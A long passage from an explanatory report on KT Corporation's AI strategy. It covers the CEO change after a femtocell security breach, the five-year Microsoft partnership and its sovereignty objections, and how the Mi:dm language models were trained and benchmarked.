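# KT Corporation's AI leadership: Kim Young-shub, the Mi:dm models and the Microsoft partnership

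## KT and its change of leadership, from Kim Young-shub to Park Yoon-young

KT Corporation is South Korea's second-largest telecommunications company. It runs mobile, broadband and television services, and sells networks, data-centre space and IT services to businesses and government. Its predecessor, Korea Telecom, was the state telephone monopoly. The government sold its last shares in 2002, and KT is now a listed company. Kim Young-shub, chief executive from August 2023 to March 2026, tried to turn KT into an AI company through both a five-year partnership with Microsoft and KT's own family of language models, Mi:dm. His successor, Park Yoon-young, has kept that goal but replaced most of the people involved.

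### A carrier without a controlling owner

Unlike many of South Korea's largest companies, KT has no founding family in control. According to KT's *Shareholder Composition*, foreign investors held 49% of the shares at the end of 2025 and the National Pension Service, the state pension fund, held 7.09%. Other domestic investors, employees and KT itself held the rest. Without a controlling owner to choose the chief executive, a committee of outside directors interviews the candidates and recommends one to the board. The nominee then needs 60% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting, a threshold high enough to give the pension fund's 7% some weight. KT also runs infrastructure that ministries regulate and parliament watches, and its chief executive has no family shareholder to protect him when politicians want him out.

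KT's process for choosing a chief executive had already failed once before Kim arrived. In March 2023 the board unanimously nominated Yun Kyung-lim, the head of KT's group transformation division, to replace the outgoing Ku Hyeon-mo (Park, 2023, *Digital transformation expert nominated as next KT CEO*, Korea Times). All four people on the shortlist were current or former KT executives. Yun never took office, and four months later the greeting in KT's *2023 ESG Report* (2023) came from Park Jong-wook, a division head standing in as chief executive.

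Quarrels over the board have continued since. Digital Today reported that shareholders complained at their March 2026 meeting about two outside directors, one who had stepped down in a dispute over holding two roles and another who faced allegations of solicitation. The head of one KT union told the meeting that the board had become the base of an "interest cartel".

### Kim Young-shub and the AICT plan

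Kim came to KT from outside, after more than 30 years at the LG group, according to the Broadband Commission's *Mr. Young Shub Kim*. He spent most of the later part of that time at LG CNS, the group's IT services firm. He was chief financial officer of LG U+, a rival carrier, from 2013 to 2015, and then ran LG CNS for eight years. GSMA's *Young Shub Kim*, a profile by the mobile operators' trade association, also lists a degree in business management and a master's in Confucian scriptures and Korean thought. Kim's plan for KT looks much like the business of an IT services firm, which designs and runs other companies' systems, often using other companies' products.

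He called the plan AICT, meaning AI added to information and communication technology. In its 2024 ESG report, KT (2024) declared that year the start of the conversion. KT meant both to rebuild its own work around AI and to sell that service to other organisations. Korean businesses use the term AX, for "AI transformation", for both activities.

The internal half began with retraining. KT ran a company degree programme in subjects including data science, AI modelling and cloud systems. Staff had to pass each stage before starting the next. About 9,800 people had taken part, though only 603 completed the 2023 curriculum, 233 of them from KT's affiliates. KT also gave employees a portal where they could use Mi:dm and OpenAI's GPT models and build small applications with them. The external half was a managed service for companies, schools, banks and government bodies. KT would plan a customer's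 AI project, supply the models and operate the result. It promised the best combination of its own and other firms' models.

That promise involved a choice that shaped the rest of Kim's record. A carrier that wants to sell AI can build its own model, buy one, or do both. Building keeps the data and the model under the carrier's control, but it takes chips, researchers and years, and the model may still be weaker than one customers can rent from abroad. Buying gets a strong model to customers quickly but makes the carrier dependent on its supplier. Kim chose to do both, which hedges the risk but means paying for two efforts and explaining to each customer which one to choose. His supporters and critics disagree about how much of its AI a national carrier has to own.

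### The breach

Kim's time at KT ended over a security breach that had little to do with language models. In early September 2025, KT customers began to report mobile payments they had not made. The attackers got in through femtocells, small base stations that KT installs in homes and businesses where the signal is poor.

According to South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2026), the attackers copied the credentials of lost KT femtocells into their own devices, and KT's network accepted them. KT had given its femtocells a ten-year validity period and did not restrict the internet addresses from which they could connect, so even foreign addresses were accepted. Customers' phones then connected to the rogue devices, which let the attackers intercept traffic between the phones and the network. The attackers combined this with victims' names, sexes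 and birth dates to start payments, and intercepted the confirmation codes sent by call or text. The access lasted from 8 October 2024 to 5 September 2025, and KT noticed it only after customers complained.

PIPC counted 16,647 subscribers whose phone numbers and device identifiers leaked. Of these, 368 lost a total of about 240 million won, or roughly $170,000. The science ministry had earlier announced 22,227 affected users and the same 368 cases of fraud, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't urges KT to waive contract termination fees over hacking incident* (2025). PIPC removed duplicates from its count, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

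The money was trivial for a company of KT's size, but the problems with its servers were more serious. While looking into the payments, the ministry's investigators found 103 types of malware on 94 KT servers, with signs of infection as early as April 2022. KT had discovered malware in March 2024, seven months after Kim took over, and had not reported it, although the law required it to. PIPC found that KT deleted logs from ten servers in April 2025, during a check prompted by a breach at another carrier, and later told investigators it had no data about the infected machines. PIPC could not establish what had happened on 38 of the servers because logs were missing, and the ministry could not verify any payment losses from before 31 July 2024. The official figures are therefore best read as a minimum.

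In July 2025, two months before the fraud became public and while the rogue femtocells were on its network, KT announced a large security programme. *KT to invest over $720 mn in information security over 5 yrs* lists 340 billion won of the spending for monitoring and "zero-trust" systems, which verify every connection instead of trusting those already inside the network.

### From the hearings to a new chief executive

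Kim appeared before the National Assembly's science and communications committee on 24 September 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KT CEO Youngseop Kim Admits Poor Femtocell Management* (2025), he conceded "many loopholes and poor management" in KT's handling of femtocells, and accepted that leaving their installation to contractors had contributed to the problems. He would not discuss resigning. He also admitted that some steps in the company's response were inadequate, but denied any intention of an organised cover-up. PIPC's later findings about deleted logs and false statements are hard to reconcile with that denial, and the regulator decided to accuse KT of obstructing its inquiry. Its published account names no executive, so it does not establish what Kim himself knew.

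Kim had changed his position by the committee's audit on 21 October. Asked whether taking responsibility included resigning, he said it did, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Amid Mounting Calls for Resignation* (2025). When another member asked whether he would step down once the matter was resolved, he closed his eyes and nodded.

In November KT started its search for a successor, and Kim decided not to seek another term. TelecomTV's *KT appoints new CEO, doubles down on AI* described his decision as taking responsibility for the company's failings after the breach. On 16 December the nomination committee, made up of eight outside directors, interviewed three finalists. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KT names former executive VP of enterprise business its new CEO* (2025) listed them as Park Yoon-young, who had run KT's enterprise business; Hong Won-pyo, a former head of the security firm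 SK Shieldus who had also held senior posts at Samsung SDS and KT; and Joo Hyung-chul, a former presidential economic adviser. The Asia Business Daily's *Park Yoon-young, Former KT President, Confirmed as Final Candidate* noted that Joo had also run SK Communications, an internet company. The committee chose Park, and the board approved him at once.

Park had joined Korea Telecom in 1992. This was his fourth attempt to become CEO, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Young Park Named as Next KT CEO*, and the board cited his record in digital transformation and in sales to businesses.

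On 29 December, the science ministry published its findings on the breach and urged KT to let every customer leave without a termination fee. Four of the five legal bodies it had consulted thought KT had broken its contractual duty to provide a secure service. Kim stayed on through the winter. On 31 March 2026, shareholders confirmed Park with more than 60% of the votes cast, for a term that runs to the 2029 meeting, as reported in The Star's *KT Corp names B2B veteran as new CEO, signals shift to AI*. On his last day, Kim apologised for the breach and said KT would keep working to become an AICT company.

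The documented reason for Kim's exit is the breach. The view that his AI strategy had also failed has a weaker basis. Digital Today reported after the handover that the prevailing view was that results had fallen short of expectations. It cited KT's failure to reach the elite group in a government project for independent Korean AI models, a muted response to Mi:dm, and fading hopes for the Microsoft partnership. KT's failure in the government project is a fact, and a damaging one, but the other two points are impressions, and the industry officials quoted are anonymous. None of this shows that the board would have removed Kim over AI if the femtocells had been secure, and the successor it chose, Park Yoon-young, promised more AI.

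### Who runs KT's AI now

Within four hours of the shareholders' vote, Park replaced the head of every unit that reports directly to him. He cut the number of executives by about 30% and merged seven regional headquarters into four zones. He also broke up a sales task force in which Kim's management had placed staff who refused a restructuring in 2024, and began sending its roughly 2,300 members back to field jobs.

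KT lost most of its senior AI people and their expertise. Shin Dong-hoon, the former chief AI officer who led development of the second generation of Mi:dm, had moved to another developer, NC AI, in January. Oh Seung-pil, the chief technology officer, and Bae Soon-min, who headed the AI Future Lab, left around the time of the handover. Digital Today reported that the heads of the AX business headquarters and the Agentic AI Lab had also left. These departures don't necessarily reflect Park's judgement of Kim's AI work, since KT had told about 30 of its roughly 90 senior executives across the company to retire, and Shin left before Park had any formal authority.

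In their place, Park set up two units. The AX Future Technology Institute does research and development under Choi Jung-kyu, who came from LG AI Research, where he had led development of the Exaone models. The AX business division sells to companies and public bodies, and its first head was Park Sang-won, formerly chief executive of Samjong KPMG's consulting business. The appointments suggest that KT still wanted people who could build a model, and that it wanted customers for it sooner than before.

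### The investment plan and the 2028 targets

Park announced at his first press conference, on 6 July 2026, that KT would become an "AX platform company" and invest 18 trillion won (about $11.8 billion).

Press reports disagree about the period. TelecomTV's *KT unveils $11.7bn AI-centric investment plan* called it a three-year plan. The Edaily reporter Yun (2026), in *KTCorporation Declares Itself an ‘AX Platform Company’*, gave five years, and then three years in a second article about the same event. That second article also contains the answer. In Yun, in *Q&A: KTCorporation CEO Park Yoon-young*, KT's head of strategy, Heo Tae-jun, explains that the money for security and networks covers three years and the money for data centres covers five. The 18 trillion is a sum of parts with different schedules:

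| Purpose | Amount (won) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Information security and IT | 4 trillion | three years |
| Networks, including 6G and satellites | 8 trillion | three years |
| AI data centres | 5 trillion | five years |
| Submarine cables | 1 trillion | no separate schedule given |

TelecomTV divided the total by three to get 6 trillion won a year, about 21% of KT's 2025 revenue of $18.5 billion. On Heo's schedule, however, KT would spend an average of about 5 trillion won a year over the first three years, excluding cables, or about 18% of that revenue. The spending would also be uneven, because Heo expected nearly half of the 12 trillion won for security and networks to fall in 2027.

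Two-thirds of the "AI" plan thus goes to a carrier's ordinary business, and the 4 trillion for security and IT is double what KT spent in the previous three years. The data-centre money is to pay for about 25 sites with a total capacity of around one gigawatt, according to the Korea Times article *New KT CEO vows $12 bil. investment* (Nam, 2026). KT owns more than 3,500 telephone exchange buildings and wants to use them to put computing close to factories and other industrial customers. Asked about the far larger spending by SK Group and the big technology companies, Park said KT would invest only to meet actual demand. The head of its cloud subsidiary said that outside the Seoul region it would sign tenants before providing facilities. This lowers the risk of empty data centres, but reaching one gigawatt depends on customers KT has yet to find.

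The newest element is the "token factory". Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, and their suppliers increasingly charge by the token. Companies that pay this way find their bills hard to predict and do not always know which model suits which task. KT proposes to put a gateway between these companies and the models. It would route each request to a suitable model, keep token use down, and produce one bill. Park argues that AI companies are poor at billing and telephone companies are very good at it. As of July he had no working demonstration, but he promised to prepare one as soon as possible.

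The token factory could succeed even if no customer chose KT's own Mi:dm models, because a broker earns its fee whichever model the customer uses. Park has also widened KT's choice of partners, adding Google, Palantir and several Korean firms while continuing to explore work with Microsoft. He also plans a business in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a fixed value, through KT's banking and card affiliates, and wants the new businesses to bring in 1 trillion won in overseas revenue by 2030.

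On 12 August, Park gave investors targets for 2028, as reported in Money Today's *KT bets on AI* (2026). KT aims to more than double its revenue from AX and to reach an operating margin of 9% and a return on equity of 9–10%. It will also buy back and retire 1 trillion won of its own shares. On the same day, KT announced a second-quarter operating profit of 648.3 billion won on revenue of 6.68 trillion won. KT said one-off sales had inflated the previous year's profit, according to the Asia Business Daily's *KT Posts 36.1% Drop in Operating Profit Due to Base Effect* (2026). The quarter's operating margin was 9.7%, already above the 2028 target, although a single quarter is a poor guide to a full year. The AX target is more demanding than the margin target, and it is the one that tests Park's strategy.

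Park Yoon-young has already replaced the head of KT's AX business division. *KT, 경영임원·상무보 25% 줄였다* (안, 2026) reports that KT's second reshuffle of the year, announced on 4 December 2026, cut the combined number of executives and junior executives by about a quarter. Kim Won-tae, a salesman who had been in charge of KT's public-sector and financial customers, took over the division from Park Sang-won after nine months. ZDNet Korea's *KT 'AX' 사업조직 전면 개편* (박, 2026) interprets the appointment as a move from strategy and consulting towards signed contracts. KT also moved development of the token factory into Kim Won-tae's division, which is responsible for selling it. Choi Jung-kyu was promoted and still heads the AX Future Technology Institute, which has laboratories for frontier AI, agentic AI and data.

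## The case for partnering with Microsoft, and the objections

Kim Young-shub made his fullest case for buying AI on 1 October 2024 at M360 APAC, a conference of mobile operators in Seoul. He had signed a five-year contract with Microsoft four days earlier. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Young-seop KT CEO "Preparing 6G Connecting Smartphones and Satellites"*, he said that carriers could not own every advanced technology, from AI to self-driving cars and humanoid robots, because trying would take too long and make them miss other opportunities. He argued that no company can lead in every field and that no single technology meets every customer's needs.

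Mobile World Live reported that Kim warned carriers not to depend entirely on outside suppliers and wanted them to keep sovereignty over data, infrastructure and "certain services". The Asia Business Daily's account of the same speech instead lists data and the rights to AI technology. The difference matters because a bank's records can stay in Seoul while a model that belongs to OpenAI processes them. That would meet the demand for control of data but probably not the demand for rights to the technology.

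At a press conference on 10 October, Kim put more emphasis on speed. He said KT's "contribution and survival strategy" was to bring in the best technology quickly while protecting sovereignty, The Asia Business Daily reported.

Speed is a good reason to buy a model, but a weaker reason to sign a five-year contract with one supplier, because a company that expects technology to change quickly should want to be free to switch. Kim himself told the M360 audience not to rely on specific technologies.

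### What the companies agreed

Talks with Microsoft began in December 2023, four months after Kim took over. On 3 June 2024, he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, signed a general agreement at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, with details to follow by September. KT already planned to use Microsoft's technology for what it called "Sovereign Cloud" and "Sovereign AI", according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Forms Strategic Partnership with Microsoft to Develop "Korean-Style Services"*.

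They signed the five-year contract on 27 September. The companies' joint announcement, which TelecomTV republished as *KT Corporation and Microsoft take 'giant step' to accelerate AI innovation*, set out the main parts:

- **Models.** KT and Microsoft would adapt OpenAI's GPT-4o to Korean language and culture, using KT's data. They would also "explore" adapting Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models, which are cheaper to run than a model like GPT-4o.
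- **Cloud.** KT would sell a Secure Public Cloud, built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, to public bodies and regulated industries such as banking.
- **AX services.** KT would set up a company to plan and carry out other firms' AI projects, at first in Korea and later in Southeast Asia. Microsoft would lend it consultants for three years.
- **Research and start-ups.** The two would open an innovation centre and do joint research. KT would invest in start-ups, and Microsoft would give them Azure credits.
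- **KT's own systems and staff.** KT would move its existing IT systems to Azure, including critical ones, and give all employees Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft would help train more than 19,000 people.

KT would therefore be Microsoft's customer as well as its partner. It also hoped the deal would help it get scarce chips. Jung Woo-jin, who ran KT's consulting group, said at the October press conference that Microsoft would be first in line for Nvidia's H200 processors and that KT was preparing to be the first to bring them to Korea, according to The Korea Times' *KT to debut Korea-specific AI model with Microsoft next year*.

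### Who pays what

KT put the investment at 2.4 trillion won, or about $1.8 billion, over five years. Half was for data centres and graphics processors, and the rest was for research, marketing and the Korean models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KT, Microsoft to develop a Korean ChatGPT by 2025* (2024).

The Korea Times reported that KT and Microsoft would invest this sum together, but their joint announcement describes an investment from KT and a "resource commitment" of infrastructure and people from Microsoft. That suggests KT provides most of the cash and Microsoft contributes mainly in kind, though the companies have not published a split.

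They have not published the contract either, so its terms on minimum purchases of Azure are not public. The best evidence comes from Lee Hoon-ki, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee. *KT-MS 클라우드 전환 사업 우려* (서, 2026) reports that Lee put KT's total commitment to Microsoft at about 1.365 trillion won at a parliamentary audit on 23 October 2026. Lee had asked KT how it had calculated the figure, how much fell in each year, and how much it had used, but KT did not provide the answers.

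KT has probably promised to spend a minimum amount, since a question about unused commitments would make no sense otherwise. It is not known what KT owes if it falls short, or whether the 1.365 trillion won is part of the 2.4 trillion. Spread evenly over five years, the commitment would be 273 billion won a year. KT's *有価証券報告書*, the annual report it files in Japan, gives 2025 group revenue of 28.2 trillion won and operating profit of 2.47 trillion, so that annual amount would equal about 1% of revenue and 11% of profit.

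KT also said in a separate filing that it would supply Microsoft with $450 million of network and data-centre infrastructure over 15 years, according to Yoon in *KT to supply Microsoft with $450M in network infrastructure for AI partnership*. That averages $30 million a year, or about 40 billion won at the exchange rate of the time. If Lee's figure is right, KT has promised to buy roughly seven times as much from Microsoft each year as Microsoft buys from KT.

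### The sales forecast

KT expected sales of up to 4.6 trillion won from 2025 to 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily gave the forecast by year: 269 billion won in 2025, 610 billion in 2026, 1.1 trillion in 2027, 1.3 trillion in 2028 and 1.37 trillion in 2029.

This total is what customers pay before KT has covered its costs, so the 2.2 trillion won left after subtracting the 2.4 trillion of investment is not profit. If KT resells Azure capacity, for example, it has to pass part of the customer's money on to Microsoft. It also has to pay the engineers who run the customer's project. To recover 2.4 trillion won from 4.6 trillion in sales by 2029, the investors would have to keep 52 won of every 100 after running costs.

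KT as a whole had an operating margin of less than 9% in 2025. Comparing 52% with that figure is a little harsh, since operating profit is calculated after a charge for past investment, and data centres built under the deal will keep earning after 2029. But 52% would still be a remarkable margin for a business that sells consulting and other companies' technology.

The forecast has two further problems. Nearly three-fifths of the sales fall in 2028 and 2029, and it is unclear how much of the money would be new. The Korea Times described the total as "additional" sales from the partnership, while Jung, as quoted by The Asia Business Daily, called it the revenue forecast for the AX business, which could include customers KT would have won without Microsoft.

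Outsiders cannot check the first years either. KT refused to give Lee the business's results or a record of what Microsoft had invested, saying they were trade secrets. After KT reported its results for the last quarter of 2025, Min-ha Choi, an analyst at Samsung Securities, asked why its sales to businesses seemed to be growing more slowly than its rivals', according to Fintool's *Min-ha Choi*. This is discouraging, but it is only weak, indirect evidence about the partnership, because those sales cover far more than the Microsoft products.

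### What KT delivered

KT launched both of its main Microsoft products, but months late.

| Promised in October 2024 | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Korean model based on GPT-4o | second quarter of 2025 | launched as SOTA K on 29 September 2025 |
| Industry models based on Phi-3.5 | second quarter of 2025 | absent from the partnership launches in KT's fourth-quarter results |
| Secure Public Cloud | first quarter of 2025 | moved to the second quarter, then launched on 12 November 2025 |
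| AX services subsidiary | first quarter of 2025 | by March 2025, plans for a team of 300 from KT and Microsoft |

SOTA K is GPT-4o with further training on Korean material, starting with textbooks, encyclopedias, news articles and literature. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KT and MS Launch 'SOTA K', an AI Model Tailored for Korea*, KT tested it on its own Korean benchmarks and reported that it beat the original GPT-4o in language, reasoning, cultural knowledge and specialist subjects, including on civil service and naturalisation exams.

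These results support the claim that Korean training improved the model. They don't show that a customer should choose it, because KT designed the test and compared SOTA K only with the model it was built on, which was more than a year old by the launch. A customer in late 2025 would have wanted a comparison with the newest foreign models and with Mi:dm.

Four organisations had tried SOTA K by then. Meritz Fire & Marine Insurance used it to summarise policies and write call-centre scripts, and the educational broadcaster EBS used it to write school questions. Yonsei Medical Center tested it on patient guidance drawn from records that mix Korean and English. KEPCO, the state power company, was considering connecting the model to its internal systems. KT planned to use SOTA K in its own consumer services before selling it more widely.

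**The Secure Public Cloud** took longer. In October 2024, Oh Seung-pil, then KT's technology chief, admitted that its security was not completely ready and that adapting it to Korean regulations would require joint development. By March 2025, KT employees were testing it as an internal system, according to The Korea Times' *KT eyes shift from telecom to AI tech firm* (2025).

The service runs on Azure, but by default it stores and manages all data in Korea. It encrypts data on disk and as it crosses the network, as cloud services commonly do. An ordinary server has to decrypt data in its memory to work on it, and someone with deep enough access to the machine could read it there. KT's service also uses "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted in memory.

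Star News Korea (2025) reported that customers create, store and manage their own encryption keys in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys, and use them to control encryption at every stage. If the system works as described, neither KT nor Microsoft can read a customer's data without the customer's key.

KT had announced the cloud for public bodies and finance. At launch it put finance and manufacturing first, with other industries to follow.

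KT's plans for the AX business changed. In October 2024, KT denied that the planned subsidiary would merely sell Microsoft products, and said it was meant to attract experts who could solve customers' problems. Five months later, Kim described a dedicated team of 300 people from KT and Microsoft. He still planned to create the joint investment fund he had announced alongside the subsidiary.

Jeon Seung-rok, a KT sales manager, gave the most detailed account of customers in an interview with Microsoft less than a year into the contract. He said a large, unnamed cosmetics company had bought Copilot and Microsoft's data services through KT. KT had also supplied GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to a financial firm, which he called a first for the Korean industry. To enable similar sales, a KT team was using regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try services that the rules would otherwise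 block.

Jeon also said that KT had won a contract for an online shopping mall in the farm sector, which to his knowledge was Microsoft Korea's biggest e-commerce deal. This was probably the mall of NongHyup, the agricultural cooperative. In August 2026, KT announced that it had moved the NongHyup mall to a public cloud and signed an agreement with NongHyup's business arm and Microsoft Korea to add AI services (Yun, 2026, *KTCorporation Migrates Nonghyup Mall to Public Cloud*).

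Jeon used KT's own use of Copilot as a selling point, since about 10,000 of its employees were using it. KT employed 14,701 people at the end of 2025, down from 19,737 two years earlier, so this was a clear majority, though short of the "all employees" in the announcement. He also acknowledged that Microsoft's procedures for partners had not run smoothly, and that KT was still in conflict with the sales staff and partners who already served Microsoft's Korean customers.

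### The sovereignty objection

Critics of the deal worry about who owns the model as well as where KT keeps its data. KT advertises data sovereignty as a principle of SOTA K, but SOTA K is built on GPT-4o, which belongs to OpenAI. OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's parameters, so KT cannot take the model to another supplier or run it on machines of its own choosing. If OpenAI and Microsoft withdraw GPT-4o, KT will have to adapt and test a new model.

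American law is another difficulty. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can demand data that an American company controls, wherever it is stored, so keeping data in Korea does not fully protect it. The US government could also restrict what American companies supply abroad, in which case even a customer with full control of its encryption keys would lose the service.

Another objection is that KT depends too much on one supplier. Under the contract, Microsoft provides access to the model, the cloud that KT's own systems run on, the office software and some of the consultants. KT even trained Mi:dm, its alternative to foreign models, on Azure. As KT moves more of its work to Microsoft, leaving becomes more expensive and KT's bargaining position at renewal gets weaker.

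Lee Hoon-ki has pressed this last point furthest. At the October 2026 audit he asked whether information about Korean telecommunications could become dependent on a foreign company, and whether KT would keep control of its data. He also wanted the government to find out whether KT could recover the data or move it to another cloud after the contract ended. His reported questions did not mention American law. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, agreed that a survey might be needed to see whether these risks were real, but said the government had to consider how to approach a private company's business.

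Kim replied in October 2024 that there was "no need to worry too much", because Microsoft already served governments and banks in Europe while maintaining sovereignty. That shows some cautious customers accept Microsoft's terms, but the legal exposure may remain. KT's other answer, customer-held keys, is better, at least on secrecy, because Microsoft could then hand over only data that it cannot read. The keys wouldn't prevent an interruption of service.

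KT's answer to the objection about ownership was Mi:dm. Shin Dong-hoon, then its chief AI officer, said in July 2025 that KT had "never believed in giving up on our technology", as quoted in *KT upgrades Korean LLM, eyes sovereign AI lead*. This is a fair reply only if Mi:dm can do the work that customers would otherwise give to SOTA K. The year before, Oh had described a narrower aim for Mi:dm, saying it would meet companies' demand for small models and was not competing with the largest ones.

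KT also responded to the fear that Azure would push aside its own cloud subsidiary, KT Cloud. Choi Ji-woong, who ran the subsidiary, expected the deal to bring more Azure business into its data centres and give its customers more choice. When KT launched the Secure Public Cloud, it promised to offer KT Cloud and Amazon's AWS alongside it. This lets new customers pick another cloud at the start, but it does not help KT move its own systems off Azure.

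The objection is thus weakest on the secrecy of customers' data and strongest on KT's ability to leave. Kim wanted carriers to keep sovereignty over infrastructure, so his agreement to move KT's critical IT systems to Azure also counts against him by his own standard. KT could settle much of the argument by publishing the terms on which it can leave Microsoft, and commercial secrecy is a poor reason not to give parliament at least an outline of them.

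### Park's wider circle of partners

Park Yoon-young kept the partnership but stopped presenting it as the centre of KT's plan. At his July 2026 press conference, he said the work with Microsoft had brought in new Azure customers, made cloud operations more stable and improved KT staff's AI skills, but he gave no figures. According to Yun (2026), in *Park Yoon-young, CEO of KTCorporation*, he said KT would keep its basic position on Microsoft but avoid relying too heavily on one partner.

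The partners Park named included Google and Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software. He also named three Korean companies: Upstage, which develops language models; Rebellions, which designs AI chips; and Saltlux, which makes language software. The shift had begun before he arrived. KT's *Earnings Call Transcript* for the last quarter of 2025, Kim's last full quarter, describes early business from the Palantir partnership, mainly with financial customers.

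KT has acted on both halves of Park's position since July. It held a technical summit with twelve AX partners, including Microsoft, to train its employees in AI agents and automation (박, 2026, *KT, MS와 AI 에이전트·업무자동화 실전 교육*). Later in September it widened its cooperation with Okestro Cloud, a Korean firm, to cover data centres and graphics processors as well as AX services (한, 2026, *오케스트로 클라우드, KT와 AI 사업 키운다*). On 30 September it appeared with Microsoft and AWS at an event in Daejeon for manufacturers and defence companies (박, 2026, *KT, 충청 제조·방산 AX 공개*).

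More partners give KT some bargaining power and let it match the supplier to the customer. But Google, Palantir and Amazon are American too, so adding them doesn't reduce KT's exposure to American law. Only the Korean partners can help with that. And if KT really has committed 1.365 trillion won to Microsoft, every workload it sends elsewhere makes that commitment harder to meet.

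## The case for KT's own models: how Mi:dm was built and how it performs

KT justifies building its own model by arguing that many language models can write Korean but few know much about Korea. According to KT's technical report, *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), most developers train on too little Korean text or on poor-quality Korean text, so Korean users get answers that are stilted, have the wrong emotional tone, or are sometimes in another language. KT wants to build what it calls "Korea-centric AI", a model that has absorbed the values and common sense of Korean society.

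This argument is separate from the one about sovereignty. SOTA K, for example, might answer questions about Korea well and still belong to OpenAI. To justify the cost of Mi:dm, KT has to show that the model answers such questions better than foreign models of similar size, and that KT controls it.

KT launched the first Mi:dm in October 2023, although it has since given Mi:dm 1.0's release date as May 2024. The second generation followed in July 2025, in a Base version with 11.5 billion parameters and a Mini version with 2.3 billion. Both have open weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. KT used some of Mi:dm 1.0's answers as examples of what the new model should avoid.

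### The training text

Good Korean text is scarce. KT's largest source was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and it put the Korean pages through an eight-stage filter:

1. Delete near-duplicate documents.
2. Delete pages with hashtags, long strings of dots or odd punctuation.
3. Delete text with statistically abnormal word sequences, which is probably incoherent.
4. Find and repair corrupted characters.
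5. Delete pages that score badly on two classifiers, one for general quality and one for educational value.
6. Delete toxic or biased pages, using a classifier based on KT's own categories.
7. Delete repeated lines within a page.
8. Fix the formatting, and remove or anonymise personal information.

KT discarded more than 80% of the raw Korean web text in this way. It added licensed news articles, books and dictionaries, as well as public collections that made up about 10% of the total. It excluded its own customers' data, which was the right decision for privacy but meant that its millions of phone subscribers gave it no advantage in training data over a company without a network.

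About 14% of the training text was synthetic, written by language models. The collected text was heavy on the humanities and social sciences, and only 0.1% of it was applied science, so KT generated textbook-style passages on subjects with little coverage. KT also recovered some of the pages it had rejected. A model picked out the main topic and the relevant paragraphs, then rewrote them as a clean document, which went back through the filter.

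KT also rewrote English web pages as Korean documents, for example as reading passages in the style of the university entrance exam. This is a little at odds with its aim of building a model grounded in Korean thinking, but the foreign origin matters less in subjects like physics, mathematics and computer science, where KT's early models were weakest.

The last component was the tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens a model reads. Korean attaches particles and endings to its words, and a tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to break these words into many small pieces. KT designed its own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, to follow the structure of Korean words. Using fewer tokens per sentence reduces the computing needed to train and run a model.

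### From 32 layers to 48

A language model like Mi:dm is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adjusts it. Models with more layers are generally more capable, but training a deep model from the start is expensive. KT instead trained a model with 32 layers and 8 billion parameters from scratch, then made it deeper by copying some of its layers, a technique called depth up-scaling.

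To choose which layers to duplicate, KT compared each layer's input vector *x* with its output vector *y* using cosine similarity, (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. KT averaged the result over many tokens and found values close to 1 from the 7th layer to the 29th. A layer that changes its input so little can run twice without much harm. KT copied 16 layers from this range, bringing the total to 48. This added 3.5 billion parameters, or about 0.22 billion per added layer.

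KT tested the model before the copying, straight after it, and again after training on another 100 billion tokens:

| Test | 32 layers | 48 layers, no further training | 48 layers, 100 billion more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English exam questions) | 51.9 | 52.1 | 62.6 |
| KMMLU (Korean exam questions) | 29.4 | 29.6 | 47.7 |
| HAERAE (knowledge of Korea) | 56.2 | 56.8 | 78.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 14.5 | 12.9 | 49.2 |

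The copying itself barely lowered performance, with only a small loss in maths. The later gains are large. The model had been scoring only slightly above 25 on KMMLU, which is what guessing would score because each question has four possible answers.

However, these results don't show how much the extra layers helped. KT published no scores for a 32-layer model with the same 100 billion tokens of further training. Those tokens came from its most carefully selected data, which could account for most of the improvement.

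For its next model, KT tested three ways of adding layers to an existing model, measuring each version before any retraining, according to its technical report, *Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro* (2026). Copying randomly chosen layers cut the GSM8K score from 80.4 to 66.7, while choosing them by cosine similarity cut it only to 78.2. The third method generated new layers instead of copying old ones, using a separate predictor trained on the relationships between neighbouring layers. It left GSM8K at 80.5 and raised KMMLU from 52.1 to 57.2. So the choice of layers matters a lot, and KT's method for Mi:dm 2.0 was reasonable but not the best available.

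### Shrinking the model for small devices

KT made the Mini version by shrinking the Base model in two steps. It first pruned the Base model to about 5 billion parameters and trained the result to imitate the original's outputs, a process called distillation. It then pruned this half-size model to 2.3 billion parameters and distilled again, using both larger models as teachers. The intermediate model helps because a very small model learns poorly from a much larger one.

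KT kept all 48 layers but made each one narrower, reducing the vectors from 4,096 numbers to 1,792. Earlier research had found that deep, narrow models usually do better than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters.

KT tested the approach on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The distilled version scored 42.5 on MMLU, against 26.9 for a version trained from scratch, and used about 4.5 times less computing. On most of the other English tests, the two versions scored within about a point of each other.

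### How Mi:dm 2.0 compared with its rivals

KT compared the finished Base model with several others, including Qwen3-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba and the 7.8-billion-parameter version of LG's Exaone 3.5.

| Test | Mi:dm 2.0 Base | Qwen3-14B | Exaone 3.5 7.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean society and culture (average) | 78.4 | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| HAERAE | 81.5 | 68.4 | 72.9 |
| KMMLU | 57.3 | 55.4 | 52.6 |
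| Korean comprehension (average) | 76.1 | 76.8 | 67.2 |
| Korean reasoning (average) | 44.8 | 48.8 | 39.5 |
| English MMLU | 73.7 | 82.7 | 69.0 |

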